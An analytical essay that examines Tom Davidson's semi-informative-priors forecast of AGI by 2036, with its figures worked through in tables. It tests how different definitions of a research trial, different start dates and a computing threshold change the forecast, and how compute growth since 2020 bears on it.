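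Davidson rejects the obvious unit of research effort, one person working for one year, because in a growing field each year would contain more trials than the last. The chance of AGI would peak sharply, with success much more likely after about 50 years than after 30 or 70, and someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is has no reason to expect such a peak. Even after a thousand years of growing effort without success, the model would still assign the next year as high a chance as ever.

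He instead defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This suits someone who can't say whether AGI needs ten thousand researcher-years or ten million.

The definition also fits a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

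Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier, and negative if past progress makes it harder. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because the research workforce grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is total researcher-years. Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is 0.5.

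He then assumes that every 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, though one could instead give equal chances to equal absolute steps. The definition leaves out any benefit of spreading work over time. Doubling the total in two years counts as much as doubling it in twenty, which may overstate progress in a fast-growing field.

### Researcher-years since 1956 and since 2000

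If total researcher-years grow at a constant rate, every year contains the same number of trials. Davidson applies his first-trial probability of 1/300 a year to a field that grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, the total grows by a factor of about 10^5.5 over the median wait of 299 years, so he gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the total has grown that much.

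AI research has grown faster than this. Davidson uses 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers over the previous two decades. At 11%, the total grew by 2.90 factors of ten from 1956 to 2020 and grows by another 0.73 by 2036. The formula P = m/(M + n + m) works with these figures directly. A factor of ten contains about 231 trials of 1%, but P is a ratio, so the unit cancels:

0.73/(5.47 + 2.90 + 0.73) = 8%.

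Starting in 2000 leaves only 0.91 orders of magnitude of failure and raises the result to 10%. The table also includes Davidson's high-end case, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth.

| | Central case | High-end case |
|---|---|---|
| Median growth needed (M), in factors of ten | 5.47 | 1.81 |
| Growth without AGI since 1956 (n) | 2.90 | 4.13 |
| Growth without AGI since 2000 (n) | 0.91 | 1.29 |
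| Growth from 2021 to 2036 (m) | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | 8% | 15% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 | 10% | 25% |

The later start raises the central forecast by 28%, compared with 13% when trials are calendar years. Fast growth has the same effect as a higher first-trial probability. A year of 11% growth contains as many trials as two and a half years at 4.3%, so the central case gives the same forecasts as calendar-year trials with a first-trial probability of about 1/122. The high-end case is equivalent to a first-trial probability of about 1/29, well above the 1/50 that Davidson finds hard to justify for calendar years. Anyone who accepts the high-end forecast of 25% with the later start must believe that the field's growth justifies this much extra optimism.

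The forecast depends on what counts as normal growth. The fastest-growing individual fields in Davidson's source grew at up to 8.6% a year. If the first-trial probability of 1/300 describes a field growing that fast, AI's growth is only slightly unusual. The central forecast is then 5.1% with a start date of 1956 and 5.9% with a start date of 2000.

The 11% growth rate comes from papers published after about 2000, so it is also an extrapolation for the years in dispute. If the field grew by 4.3% a year until then, the forecast with a 1956 start would be 9.2%, and the later start would add only one percentage point. But Davidson's researcher counts for 1956 and 2019 imply average growth of 13% a year, so slow early growth seems unlikely.

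Moving the start to 2000 removes the earlier failures from the count but keeps the earlier work in the total. This suits someone who attributes those failures to the weak computers of the time, but someone who thinks serious work only began in 2000 should restart the total as well. The new total would grow very quickly at first, so the years just after 2000 would contain many more failed trials.

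Davidson leaves his central researcher-year estimate at 8% because a later start would raise it but fewer virtual successes would lower it. With 0.5 virtual successes and a 1956 start, the central estimate drops to 6% and the high-end estimate to 9%. He gives the two adjustments roughly equal weight, so they nearly cancel. But someone who accepts both should still raise the estimate, because after a late start there are few failures to update on, and lowering the number of virtual successes then has little effect.

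### A threshold instead of a year

For computing power, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred the total used in all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

Davidson's early start is $1 of computing in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3, a language model that used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to a rise of 17.7 orders of magnitude since 1956. For 2036 he assumes that prices fall another hundredfold and that the largest run costs either $100 million or $100 billion, which adds 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

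The late start is 10^21 FLOP. Davidson supposes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find faults. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, two weeks (about a million seconds) comes to 10^21 FLOP. On these assumptions, nobody could have built AGI with less computation than that, so failures below that level are not evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

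The case for starting in 2000 uses the same estimate of the brain, but it depends on when somebody could have bought a fast enough machine. The threshold depends instead on how much computation developers actually used, and they reached it much later. GPT-3 exceeded it by a factor of only about 300, or 2.5 orders of magnitude.

Davidson combines this start with what he calls the evolutionary anchor. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP. The anchor gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a single system uses that much. From 10^21 to 10^41 is 20 factors of ten, so M is 20. With $100 billion of spending, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

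6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 22%.

If M stays at 20 but failures are counted from $1 in 1956, n rises from 2.5 to 17.7 and the forecast falls to about 14%. The late start alone therefore raises the forecast by about half. The effect is larger if the 50% point stays at 10^41 FLOP regardless of the start. That point is 35 orders of magnitude away from the $1 start in 1956, so M is 35 and the forecast is only 11%.

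The exact threshold matters less. Making it a hundred times lower or higher, while keeping the even chance at 10^41, gives 19% or 26%.

Davidson's lifetime anchor shows how much the start date can matter. It assigns an even chance to AGI being developed by 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computation a brain performs in its first thirty years. The evolutionary anchor assumes 10^17 times more computation, yet the lifetime anchor gives a lower forecast, 16% instead of 22% with the same spending. This is because Davidson counts failures from 1956, and the lifetime anchor already implied about an even chance of AGI by 2020.

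If the lifetime anchor also started at 10^21 FLOP, M would be 3 and the forecast would jump to 54%. Davidson doesn't combine the lifetime anchor with that threshold, partly because he considers the anchor aggressive and the threshold conservative. He doesn't literally believe either anchor, and he admits that using the brain and evolution in this way departs from the spirit of his project.

Davidson's summary shows the high-end computing forecast rising from 22% to 28% with a late start, but the start date isn't the only difference between the two figures. The 22% already gives half its weight to late starts, and the 28% matches a different model, which spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 factors of ten from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, or 4% each, and leaves 20% for higher amounts. GPT-3 covered the first 2.5 factors without reaching AGI, which rules out 10%, so the next 6.3 contain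 25 of the remaining 90 points, or 28%. In this model, each failure raises the chance for the next factor of ten because AGI will still probably arrive before 10^41, whereas in the evolutionary anchor each failure lowers it.

### Failures since 2020

The number of failures counted from the threshold has more than doubled since Davidson wrote. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. The largest known run in Epoch AI's current summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already cited that estimate in September.

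GPT-3 is 2.5 factors of ten above the threshold, and Grok 4 is 5.7 above it. If the count starts from $1 in 1956, the same growth raises the number of failures from 17.7 to 20.9 factors of ten, an increase of less than a fifth.

If none of these systems was AGI, and the largest run in 2036 is still the $100 billion one Davidson assumed, 3.1 factors of ten remain. The evolutionary anchor then gives 3.1/(20 + 5.7 + 3.1), or 11%, half its earlier figure. As with calendar years, most of the fall comes from having fewer trials left. The forecast would have fallen to 12% even if the new failures were not counted as evidence. Grok 4 used nearly as much computation as Davidson's $100 million scenario allowed for 2036.

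The time left may be the wrong guide to how many trials remain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow by the remaining 3.1 orders of magnitude in about four and a half years.

A measure based only on the largest run has a serious weakness. Progress can also occur without adding any trials, because a model below the record adds nothing to the count, however capable it is. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by the AI company Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A reply pointed out that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could have used more.

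### How late starts keep their weight

Davidson takes a weighted average over the different measures of effort. Each choice of all four inputs is an update rule, and a hyperprior sets the rules' starting weights. He then multiplies each weight by the probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 under that rule, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. For a rule with one virtual success, that probability is M/(M + n).

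Suppose two rules start with equal weight. One counts calendar years from 1956, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and implies an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020. The other counts researcher-years from 1956, with growth of 21% a year, and implies a 51% chance. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, the second rule's weight falls from 50% to 38%, and the combined forecast for 2036 falls from 7.6% to 6.8%.

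If the researcher-year rule starts in 2000, it gave a 77% chance of no AGI and keeps 48% of the weight. The combined forecast barely changes, from 9.9% to 9.7%. The late start therefore raises the forecast both by increasing the rule's own estimate from 11% to 16% and by helping the rule keep its weight.

The same thing happens when the alternative is that AGI is impossible. If that possibility starts with a weight of 20%, the failures raise it to 33% when the fast-growth rule starts in 1956, but only to 25% when the rule starts in 2000.

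A late start date is easy to abuse. A rule that starts in 2000 loses no weight for the earlier years without AGI, just as if it had given AGI zero probability in those years. Someone who chooses the date after seeing those years pass can keep an optimistic rule and avoid the evidence against it. Davidson says that the starting weights must not reflect the past failures to develop AGI. A late start therefore needs a reason that would be convincing without knowledge of those failures, such as a minimum requirement for computing power.

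### The weights behind 1%, 8% and 18%

Davidson's three overall estimates use these starting weights.

| Update rule | Low-end | Central | High-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50%, from 1956 | 30%, from 1956 | 10%, from 2000 |
| Researcher-years | 30%, from 1956 | 30%, from 1956 | 40%, from 2000 |
| Computing, from $1 in 1956 | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| Computing, from 10^21 FLOP | 0% | 15% | 20% |
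| AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

His summary misleadingly describes the central start date as "85% on 1956, 15% on 2000". The appendix shows that the 15% belongs to the evolutionary anchor, which has a threshold of 10^21 FLOP. No central rule starts in 2000. The 85% also includes the 10% weight on AGI being impossible, which has no start date.

Davidson reports in a footnote that moving the start date to 2000 for the calendar-year and researcher-year rules raises the central result only from 7.3% to 7.4%. He also gives the starting figure as 7.5% and, rounded, as 8%. The rise looks too small, since the later date adds about two percentage points to the researcher-year rule alone. Recalculating from the weights in the appendix gives a rise from 7.4% to 8.1%. Moving only the calendar-year rule gives the footnote's 7.4%, so the footnote may describe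 that case.

The computing threshold affects the central estimate more than the year 2000 does. Counting the evolutionary anchor's failures from $1 of computing in 1956, with M still at 20, lowers the central result from 7.4% to 6.0%. The anchor has only 15% of the starting weight but contributes almost two fifths of the total probability of AGI by 2036, partly because its late start excludes the earlier failures.

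The high-end estimate depends much more on late starts. Half its weight is on rules that begin in 2000, and another fifth is on the threshold. It also uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and fast growth in research and computing. Moving the calendar-year and researcher-year rules back to 1956 lowers the estimate from 18% to 14%. Also starting the evolutionary anchor in 1956 lowers it to 11%.
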